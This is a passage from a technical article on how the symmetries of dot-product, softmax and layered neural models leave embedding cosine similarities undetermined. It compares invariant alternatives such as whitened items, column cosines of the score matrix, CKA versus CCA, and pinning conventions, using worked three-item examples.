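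Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical consequence with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. They trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, and others to minimise the absolute or squared differences between the student's and teacher's logits. The bird pictures also have labelled attributes, such as crest colour, and "attribute accuracy" measures how well a linear classifier can predict these from the student's vectors.

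| | KL | Absolute logit difference | Squared logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: label accuracy | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic data: mean canonical correlation with teacher | 0.580 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100: label accuracy | 0.480 | 0.492 | 0.493 |
| CIFAR-100: mean canonical correlation with teacher | 0.515 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Birds: label accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
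| Birds: mean canonical correlation with teacher | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Birds: attribute accuracy | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On the bird data, the KL students named the species slightly better than the other students did, but their vectors had lost nearly all the linear information about attributes. Guessing would score 0.03, and the teachers scored 0.92. In a plot of the synthetic data, class 1 lay next to classes 2 and 6 for the teacher and for a student trained on absolute logit differences, but not for a KL student.

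On the synthetic data and the bird data, the logit-trained students ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Some of the KL students' poor results may therefore come from less successful training rather than from KL divergence itself.

Matching logits also does nothing about C, so even a student that reproduced every logit exactly could have different cosines from its teacher.

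### What different layers allow

Inside a network, a change to one layer's vectors preserves the predictions if the neighbouring weights can undo it. For a layer with a nonlinear function σ, this means that applying C before σ must have the same effect as applying some other invertible matrix after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) calls the maps with this property the intertwiner group of σ. The group depends on the type of layer:

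| Vectors | Maps that neighbouring weights can undo | Effect on cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear maps | all of GL(k) | as in a dot-product model |
| After ReLU units | reordering the units and multiplying each by its own positive factor | can change, but a cosine of 0 stays 0 |
| After GELU or sigmoid units | reordering the units | none |
| After root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation, before any learned factors | rotations | none |

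Cain's proposition that a linear readout allows any transformation in GL(k) concerns only the weights after the hidden vectors. The weights before them must also be able to produce the transformed vectors, and ReLU units can't produce negative coordinates. Inserting an arbitrary C from GL(k) as an extra layer after the ReLU units shows that the readout can compensate for C, but the original architecture might not be able to represent the resulting network.

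ReLU units allow rescaling by positive factors, because doubling a unit's input doubles its output, but they don't allow rotations. For example, ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). A quarter turn takes the two inputs to (1, 1) and (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and no matrix could map (1, 0) to both. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the full group of allowed transformations for ReLU as permutations combined with positive diagonal matrices.

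A hidden layer of k ReLU units therefore has k − 1 free numbers that affect the cosines between its hidden vectors. Two hidden vectors with no active unit in common have a cosine of 0 under every rescaling. If they share an active unit, scaling that unit by a large enough factor brings their cosine arbitrarily close to 1.

According to *Relative Representations* (2024), every member of the group for GELU and sigmoid units is also a permutation combined with a diagonal matrix. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use. Doubling the input of a GELU or sigmoid unit doesn't multiply its output by a constant, so only the permutations remain, and they don't change any cosines.

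These groups describe changes that the neighbouring weights can undo for every input. Two deep networks might still compute the same outputs even if no such change relates their hidden vectors. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem, so although this one symmetry leaves the cosines in a GELU layer unchanged, the predictions may not determine them.

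### Normalisation and shared embeddings

RMS normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives every vector the length √k. Rotating a vector before this step gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. Any map other than a rotation or a uniform scaling stretches some vectors more than others, and no fixed matrix can undo the resulting differences in length.

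In the last layer, RMS normalisation can make the probabilities determine every cosine between inputs. Suppose two models both end with this normalisation, with any learned factors absorbed into the output vectors, and give the same probabilities. By the theorem, an invertible map relates their normalised input vectors. Both sets of vectors have the same fixed length, so the spanning condition for unit-length vectors applies. With enough varied inputs, the map must therefore be a rotation, which preserves cosines. A training corpus has far more contexts than the minimum this requires.

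This holds only for vectors taken before the learned factors are applied. As with layer normalisation, those factors reintroduce an arbitrary diagonal rescaling, which the output vectors can cancel out.

Many language models also use one set of token vectors for both input and output. In a transformer, each block adds its result to a running vector that begins with the input embedding, so the input embedding and the final vector share coordinates. Changing these coordinates by a matrix S multiplies the input embeddings by S and the output vectors by $(S^{-1})^T$. The input and output vectors can stay equal only if $S^TS = I$, so S must be a rotation.

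Sharing the vectors doesn't always remove the shift. GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for input and output, and adds a learned vector for each position to the input. Adding v to every token vector and subtracting it from every position vector leaves both the input sums and the output probabilities unchanged. GPT-2's predictions therefore don't fix the cosines between its token vectors, even though its architecture rules out most choices of C.

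### Does uneven regularisation make things worse?

Part of Steck and colleagues' conjecture can be checked by a short calculation. Consider a network of L layers with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, separated by ReLU units or by nothing, with no biases, normalisation or skip connections. Each layer has its own penalty $\lambda_l\|W_l\|^2$. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the geometric mean of the strengths and write

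$$W_l = \sqrt{\bar\lambda/\lambda_l}\;V_l.$$

The square roots multiply to 1, and scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the network computes the same function with the matrices $V_l$ as with the $W_l$. The penalty becomes $\bar\lambda\sum_l\|V_l\|^2$, which weights all the layers equally. A two-layer network with penalty strengths of 0.1 and 0.001 therefore has the same optimal predictions as one with 0.01 in both layers. The hidden vectors of the two networks differ only by a common factor, so their cosines are also the same.

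Different strengths of weight decay are thus harmless in this simple setting. In a ReLU network, weight decay also removes the freedom to rescale single units, because the penalties on each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must be equal at the optimum. However, the kind of regularisation can affect similarity. In the earlier two-film example, penalising the weights instead of the user vectors changed the cosine greatly but hardly changed the predictions. A deep model that uses dropout in some layers and weight decay in others could have similar discrepancies. Penalised biases, normalisation and skip connections also invalidate the calculation, and large language models generally have at least some of these.

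So the conjecture is right that the last layer of a softmax model inherits the ambiguity unless the architecture restricts it, and that the output vectors can also all be shifted by the same vector. It is less convincing for hidden layers, where common nonlinear units allow far fewer changes than a linear model does. Neither Steck and colleagues nor Cain tested how the cosines change when the layers of a deep network are regularised differently. Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work, although the assumptions in their paper are most likely to hold for these models. The GPT-2 comparison by Roeder and colleagues does not settle the matter, because CCA cannot distinguish a rotation from a linear map that rearranges every neighbour list. Fitting both a rotation and a general linear map between two language models, using vectors taken before the learned factors are applied,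 would show how much of the ambiguity allowed in theory occurs in practice.

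## Which similarity readings are unaffected by the symmetry?

The training objective determines a result read from a trained model only if every symmetry of the objective leaves that result unchanged. This condition applies to results such as neighbour lists, clusterings and correlations with human ratings.

Whether the symmetry affects a reading depends on the training objective, so the same reading can be unaffected in one model and affected in another. Item cosines are unaffected when separate penalties leave only rotations, but they can change under the product penalty. Someone who has the vectors but doesn't know how the model was trained has to assume the largest group, GL(k), and use only readings that depend on the scores alone.

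The table below shows which common similarity readings the symmetry affects. A linear readout is a model fitted after training to predict a label, such as a film's genre, from a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between items in one set of vectors match those in another.

| Reading | Any invertible map | Rotations and uniform scaling |
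|---|---|---|
| User-item scores | unchanged | unchanged |
| Linear relations between items | unchanged | unchanged |
| Predictions of an unpenalised linear readout | unchanged | unchanged |
| Canonical correlations with another set of vectors | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cosines between whitened items | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cosines between columns of M | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cosines between items, and the neighbours they give | can change | unchanged |
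| Order of Euclidean distances between items | can change | unchanged |
| Linear CKA with another set of vectors | can change | unchanged |
| Dot products and Euclidean distances between items | can change | change by a common factor |

Each map in the table is paired with a change to the user vectors that compensates for it. When the group of such maps is smaller, more similarity readings are unaffected. For the outputs of a ReLU layer, for example, the neighbouring weights can compensate only for reordering the units and rescaling individual units by positive factors. Dividing each unit's output by its root mean square over a fixed set of inputs therefore makes the cosines unaffected by either change.

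An unpenalised least-squares readout makes the same predictions in every version of the model, because if weights w predict a label from the vectors $b_j$, then $(C^{-1})^Tw$ makes the same predictions from the vectors $Cb_j$. A squared penalty on w removes this invariance, because w and $(C^{-1})^Tw$ usually have different lengths.

In the example with items (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), a least-squares readout without a constant term predicts item 1's label as a weighted sum of all three labels. Item 2's label has weight 0.33 and item 3's has weight 0.17, whichever version of the vectors the readout uses. With a squared penalty of strength 1, these weights are 0.27 and 0.19 in the original coordinates but 0.19 and 0.23 after the rescaling by 1/2 and 2, so the rescaling reverses which of the two labels counts for more. Evaluating embeddings with a regularised classifier therefore also measures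 the effect of their scaling.

### Why CKA belongs with cosine

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, describes CKA as one of the most widely used ways to compare networks' internal vectors. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. If X and Y hold two models' vectors for the same inputs, with the average vector subtracted from each, then

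$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^TX\|^2}{\|X^TX\|\,\|Y^TY\|}.$$

One similarity measure is the cosine between the two models' tables of dot products, with each table treated as one long vector. Rotating the embeddings or scaling them uniformly leaves it unchanged, but other invertible maps can change it.

Cain groups CKA with CCA as methods that tend to be more stable under invertible maps, but only CCA is invariant to them. The original three items and their rescaled version make identical predictions, and CCA between them is exactly 1, but CKA is 0.978. CKA is still this high even though the rescaling gives item 1 a new nearest neighbour, so it doesn't test whether neighbour lists agree.

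Kornblith and colleagues deliberately left out invariance to GL(k), arguing that the scale of each direction carries information because networks trained from different random starts have similar large components. They trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design and looked for the layer of one network most similar to a given layer of another. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10.6 per cent for the mean squared canonical correlation. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure they tried did reasonably well, and the mean squared canonical correlation slightly outperformed linear CKA.

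*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related objection. Batch normalisation, a common step inside networks, applies an invertible linear map that changes what the network does, so it isn't clear that a similarity measure should ignore such maps.

These are good reasons to use CKA for recognising layers, but a model's predictions still don't determine its CKA value. The networks in the layer test shared a design and a training procedure, which can produce the same scaling each time. Unlike batch normalisation, the maps in a dot-product model's symmetry come with a compensating change that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

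### Three readings that depend only on the scores

One way to get item similarities that no choice of C can affect is to compute them from M. With $M = U\Sigma V^T$, where Σ holds the k non-zero singular values, consider the table

$$(M^TM)^p = V\Sigma^{2p}V^T,$$

where p is any real exponent and applies only to the non-zero singular values. It has one row and one column per item, and its entries can serve as dot products between items. Bullinaria and Levy varied the same exponent for word vectors.

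Each such table has the form $BGB^T$ for some metric matrix G, so it is also a way of comparing the trained item vectors. For p = 1, G follows directly from the definition of M:

$$M^TM = (AB^T)^T(AB^T) = B\,(A^TA)\,B^T.$$

For p = 0, the table is $VV^T$, the projection onto the space that the rows of M span. The columns of B span the same space, so the standard formula for a projection gives

$$VV^T = B\,(B^TB)^{-1}B^T.$$

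Using $(B^TB)^{-1}$ as the metric matrix gives the whitened reading, because it is equivalent to applying a linear map to the item vectors that makes their second-moment matrix a multiple of the identity.

For p = 1/2, the square of $BGB^T$ has to equal $M^TM$. Writing out both sides gives the condition

$$G\,(B^TB)\,G = A^TA.$$

If $A^TA$ and $B^TB$ were positive numbers, G would be $\sqrt{A^TA/(B^TB)}$, the geometric mean of $A^TA$ and $1/(B^TB)$. For matrices, the equation has exactly one positive-definite solution, which is also called the geometric mean of $(B^TB)^{-1}$ and $A^TA$. This solution gives the cosines of the even split, which is the split we get by penalizing the two factors separately and equally.

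A change of $C$ leaves all three unchanged because when the item vectors become $Cb_j$, each metric matrix $G$ becomes $(C^{-1})^TGC^{-1}$, and the two changes cancel.

In the three-item example, with users (1, 0) and (0, 4), the ingredients are

$$(B^TB)^{-1} = \frac{1}{30}\begin{pmatrix}11&-6\\-6&6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^TA = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&16\end{pmatrix},$$

and the readings are:

| | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
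|---|---|---|---|
| Name | whitened items | balanced factors | columns of M |
| Metric matrix | $(B^TB)^{-1}$ | geometric mean | $A^TA$ |
| Cosine of items 1 and 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.976 |
| Cosine of items 1 and 3 | 0.415 | 0.899 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of items 2 and 3 | −0.073 | 0.603 | 0.928 |
| Nearest neighbour of item 1 | item 2 | item 3 | item 3 |

All three readings are invariant, but they do not all give item 1 the same neighbour. Its neighbour changes at p = 0.47, just below the even split. Invariance therefore removes the arbitrary C but does not determine what the similarity should measure. There are also other candidates, since any rule that replaces each non-zero singular value with a positive function of it gives an invariant reading.

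How much the choice of p matters depends on the spread of the singular values of M. The map from the whitened vectors (p = 0) to the vectors with exponent p has condition number $(\sigma_1/\sigma_k)^p$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_k$ are the largest and smallest singular values. In the example these are 13.4 and 1.6, so the condition number for p = 1 is 8.2. If all the non-zero singular values were equal, every p would give the same cosines. Zhao and Li point out that the eigenvalues of the product of the two encoders' second-moment matrices, $(A^TA)(B^TB)$ in matrix form, are invariant. These eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of M, so an analyst can measure the spread without building M.

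### What the column cosines measure

The reading at p = 1 is the easiest to explain to someone who knows nothing about embeddings. Two items are alike if the users' predicted scores for them are nearly proportional. Steck and colleagues propose applying cosine similarity to the predicted scores instead of the embeddings. They describe this remedy for users, whose scores are the rows of M, and the reading at p = 1 applies it to items, using the columns.

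Column cosines are practical to use even when the columns have millions of entries, because multiplying each item vector by the square root of the k-by-k matrix $A^TA$ gives k-dimensional vectors with exactly the same cosines. An ordinary search index can store these vectors. In the example, the square root has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and turns the items into (1, 4), (2, 4) and (1, 12), which are the columns of M. The same method works for every other p.

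Column cosines are close together when most scores are positive. In the example, all three are above 0.92, mainly because user 2 gives every item a high score. Subtracting each user's average score first spreads the cosines out. Item 1 then has a cosine of 0.93 with item 2 and −0.98 with item 3, so its nearest neighbour changes again. Choosing whether to include item biases in M can change the cosines just as much.

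For the output vectors of a softmax model, there is a mathematical reason for the subtraction. Adding the same vector to all the output vectors adds a constant to each row of M. Centring the rows removes that constant, so the cosines between the centred columns are invariant under both the shift and C. Subtracting the average output vector before whitening has the same effect at p = 0.

### Which items, and which users

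The whitened cosines use the metric matrix $(B^TB)^{-1}$, which is computed from a sum over the items, so they depend on which items are included. The column cosines use $A^TA$, which is a sum over the users, so they depend on which users are included.

Suppose we add copies of item 2 to the catalogue, such as sequels that every user scores the same as the original. The scores for the first three items do not change. At p = 0, with three extra copies, items 2 and 3 both have a cosine of 0.69 with item 1. With a fourth, item 3 becomes item 1's nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.73 against 0.65 for item 2. Whitening gives less weight to directions in which the catalogue has many or long vectors, so adding films like item 2 lowers its cosine with item 1. The column cosines between the original items do not change, because each one uses only the two columns it compares.

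Adding users has the opposite effect. If five more people with user 1's scores join the service, the column cosines of item 1 become 0.944 with item 2 and 0.940 with item 3, so item 2 is the nearest neighbour at p = 1. The whitened cosines stay the same unless the new users make the scores span more dimensions, in which case the old vectors could no longer represent the scores. The balanced reading, at p = 1/2, depends on both the users and the items.

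Zhao and Li make the same point for functions of two inputs. The same function can have different spectra under different distributions over its inputs, which they call reference measures. An analyst cannot make similarity independent of the choice of users, but can make that choice explicit by weighting them. For example, a streaming service that wants to know which films are alike for viewers in Brazil can compute $A^TA$ over those viewers only.

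Between p = 0 and p = 1, the dependence on users seems easier to defend for recommendations, because it makes sense to ask which users find two films alike. For word vectors, contexts take the place of users, and it is much less obvious which contexts should count. Word tests might be a better guide there. The best exponent in Bullinaria and Levy's tests was about 0.25, which matches none of the three readings in the table.

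### The price of whitening

The whitened dot product of items i and j, which is their entry in $VV^T$, is the weight that the least-squares readout gives item j's label when predicting item i. In the readout example, the weights of 0.33 and 0.17 are the whitened dot products of item 1 with items 2 and 3. The constraint $B^TB = I$ that Carrington and colleagues tested on word vectors gives the same cosines as whitening. Cain recommends whitening as one way to choose coordinates explicitly.

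The trouble starts when the number of dimensions approaches the number of items. Let h be an item's squared length after whitening, which lies between 0 and 1. Because $VV^T$ is a projection, the squares of the item's dot products with all the other items add up to

$$h(1-h).$$

The h values of all the items add up to k, the number of dimensions. With as many dimensions as items, every h is 1 and every dot product between different items is zero, which is the case where Steck and colleagues found that each item resembled only itself. With centring, the similarities can be independent of the scores even when there are fewer dimensions than items. For example, after centring and whitening, three items in two dimensions have cosines of −0.5 with each other whatever their scores, unless the original three points lie on one line.

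Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure invariant to invertible maps of one set of vectors gives the same result for every full-rank set with at least as many coordinates as examples. This is because an invertible map can turn any such set into any other. The limit does not apply to column cosines, because they also use the user vectors.

Even with many items, weak directions are a problem because whitening gives every direction the same weight, including those that contain mostly noise. In one layer with 64 units, Kornblith and colleagues found that two separately trained classifiers agreed on only about ten directions, one per class. Whitening all 64 units would give the other 54 or so directions as much weight as those ten. Discarding the weak directions first helps, but it requires a cut-off and changes the model's predictions, even if only slightly.

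Zhao and Li measured how many samples it takes to recover individual whitened coordinates, using artificial data with known answers. The error fell from 0.198 with 200 samples to 0.024 with 12,800. With 3,200 samples, it rose from 0.043 to 0.246 when they shrank the smallest gap between the squared singular values from 0.90 to 0.23. Whitened cosines are easier to recover than coordinates, because a rotation that mixes two retained directions does not change them. The only gap that matters for the cosines is the one between the last direction kept and the first one dropped.

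### Fixing the vectors by convention

Another approach is to pick one solution by convention. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) do this for word2vec's skip-gram model in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*. They want to quantify the uncertainty in word vectors using the posterior, the distribution over parameter values given the data and prior assumptions. The symmetry complicates this because changing the sign of every vector preserves the posterior, so each word's average vector over the posterior is zero.

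Their solution is to set the vectors of k contexts to the rows of a fixed invertible matrix S. Only the identity map leaves k linearly independent vectors unchanged, so no freedom remains, not even rotation. They also prove that this constraint does not reduce expressive power, since C can map a solution's k context vectors to the rows of S. They state this for any solution, but the proof inverts the matrix of the k original vectors, so those vectors have to be linearly independent.

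Pinning makes the coordinates comparable and the posterior average useful. On 85,000 observations from the MovieLens film ratings, the posterior average had a held-out log likelihood of −0.732 per observation, better than −0.780 for the single most probable solution. With 850,000 observations, the two scores were closer, at −0.638 and −0.657.

A unique solution doesn't give unique cosines in any deeper sense, however, because they depend on S. If $s_j$ lists item j's scores against the k pinned users, then $s_j = Sb_j$, and so

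$$b_j = S^{-1}s_j.$$

In the three-item example, pinning the two users changes item 1's cosines as follows:

| Pinned user vectors | Cosine with item 2 | Cosine with item 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 4) | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| (1, 2) and (4, 4) | 0 | 0.928 |

In the simplest case, shown in the second row, the convention aligns a set of users with the coordinate axes. Each item's vector is then the list of its scores against those users, so the cosine between two items is the cosine between their columns of the score matrix, restricted to those users.

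Yrjänäinen and colleagues take the pinned values from the most probable solution and report that the choice of words to pin had no effect on their results, but that finding doesn't cover the choice of values. Their prior acts as an equal separate penalty on both sets of vectors, so the most probable solution should split the scaling evenly between them, and the pinned values preserve that split. They object that Mu and colleagues' separate penalties don't identify the model because rotations remain. The objection is right for coordinates and posterior averages, but rotations don't change cosines, so removing them makes no difference to cosine similarity.

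They also compare whole models by computing the root mean square difference, over all pairs of words, between the two models' predicted probabilities that the words occur together. No invertible map affects the result, but it measures how far apart the two models are and gives no similarity between words.

Carrington and colleagues suggest a different convention for symmetric tables, such as counts of how often two words occur together. Words and contexts have the same meaning in these tables, so one can look for a C that makes the two sets of vectors equal. If such a C exists, then $BB^T = M$, which gives the balanced reading. Some symmetric tables have no such C. For example, if two words have a score of 1 with each other and 0 with themselves, equal vectors would need length zero and a dot product of 1, which is impossible. The table $(M^TM)^{1/2}$ still exists, and gives the two words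 a cosine of 0.

### A similarity taken from the prediction formula

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, also arrived at an item similarity, but they did so while trying to explain a television recommender's suggestions by naming shows the user had already watched. Their model gives each user-show pair a confidence $c_{uj}$, which is 1 if the user hasn't watched the show and increases with the amount watched. It fits a target of 1 for watched shows and 0 for the rest, with separate penalties of equal weight on the user and show vectors.

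For fixed show vectors, the best vector for user u has an exact formula. Substituting it into the predicted score for show i gives

$$a_u\cdot b_i = \sum_{j\ \text{watched by}\ u} \left(b_i^T W_u b_j\right)c_{uj}, \qquad W_u = (B^TD_uB + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $D_u$ is the diagonal matrix of the user's confidences. The prediction is now a sum with one term per watched show. Hu and colleagues call $b_i^TW_ub_j$ the similarity of shows i and j from user u's viewpoint, and use the largest terms as the explanation.

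$W_u$ is a metric matrix, and with equal confidences and no penalty it would be the whitening matrix $(B^TB)^{-1}$. Only rotations leave the term λI unchanged, but the separate penalties in Hu and colleagues' objective allow no other freedom, so the similarities are unaffected. Applying the same formula to vectors from a model with a product penalty would give similarities that depend on C.

Because $D_u$ differs between users, so does the similarity. With the three example items, no penalty, and a confidence of 41 for a watched show (the value for one full viewing with the constant that worked well in the paper's experiments), the similarity of items 1 and 2 is 0.34 for a viewer who has watched only item 3 and 0.009 for one who has watched only item 2. For the second viewer, multiplying the similarity by the confidence shows that item 2 contributes 0.38 to the predicted score for item 1,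 so the low similarity doesn't mean that item 2 is irrelevant. This product has a clear meaning, but the similarity is hard to interpret on its own.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with three recommendations to one viewer. The shows with the five largest terms for *Spider-Man* include *Batman: The Series* and *Superman: The Series*, and those for a hospital documentary are mostly about babies and adoption. The top five shows account for only 35 to 40 per cent of each recommendation. The explanations look sensible, but three examples from one account are weak evidence. The stronger argument for the method is that its terms add up to a testable prediction, which ordinary item cosines need not do.

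### A check that an analyst can run

The symmetry is easy to test on a trained model by applying a random invertible C to the item vectors and the compensating change to the user vectors, then confirming that the scores agree up to rounding. The next step is to recompute the finding, whether a neighbour list, a set of clusters or a score on a word test. Cain's experiments follow this procedure. A rotation is a useful control, because any change in a cosine under a rotation indicates a bug.

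The maps should come from the model's symmetry group. For a model with separate penalties, that group contains only rotations, and it is more useful to test whether training reached the solution that the penalties select. If it did, and the penalties are equal, $A^TA$ and $B^TB$ should be equal. Both are k-by-k matrices, so comparing them takes little compute. A large difference means that the cosines still depend on the starting vectors or the optimiser.

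One changed result is enough to show that a finding depends on C. Surviving most random maps, on the other hand, proves very little. In the three-item example, item 2 is nearer to item 1 than item 3 is exactly when

$$3G_{11} + 2G_{12} > G_{22},$$

which makes it possible to calculate how often a random map changes the neighbour. If C has a fixed condition number and stretches the vectors in a uniformly random direction, the shares are:

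| Condition number of C | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour changes, starting from the original vectors | 0% | 23% | 33% | 35% |
| Neighbour changes, starting from the rescaled vectors | 0% | 0% | 25% | 28% |

Someone starting from the original vectors would find that item 2 remains the nearest neighbour under about two thirds of the maps or more, while someone starting from the rescaled vectors would find item 3 similarly robust. Both would be testing the same model, but each would mainly confirm the nearest neighbour in the vectors they started with.

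When a finding does change, the analyst has to choose a metric and report it with the result, including the formula for G, the items or users used to compute it, any centring or discarded directions, and the number of dimensions. Recomputing the finding at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and again with some of the items or users left out, is more informative than trying more random maps, because somebody might reasonably have chosen any of the recomputed versions. Another person can use the model's predictions to reproduce a claim such as "Item 3 is the nearest neighbour of item 1 by the cosine of predicted scores, over these two users."
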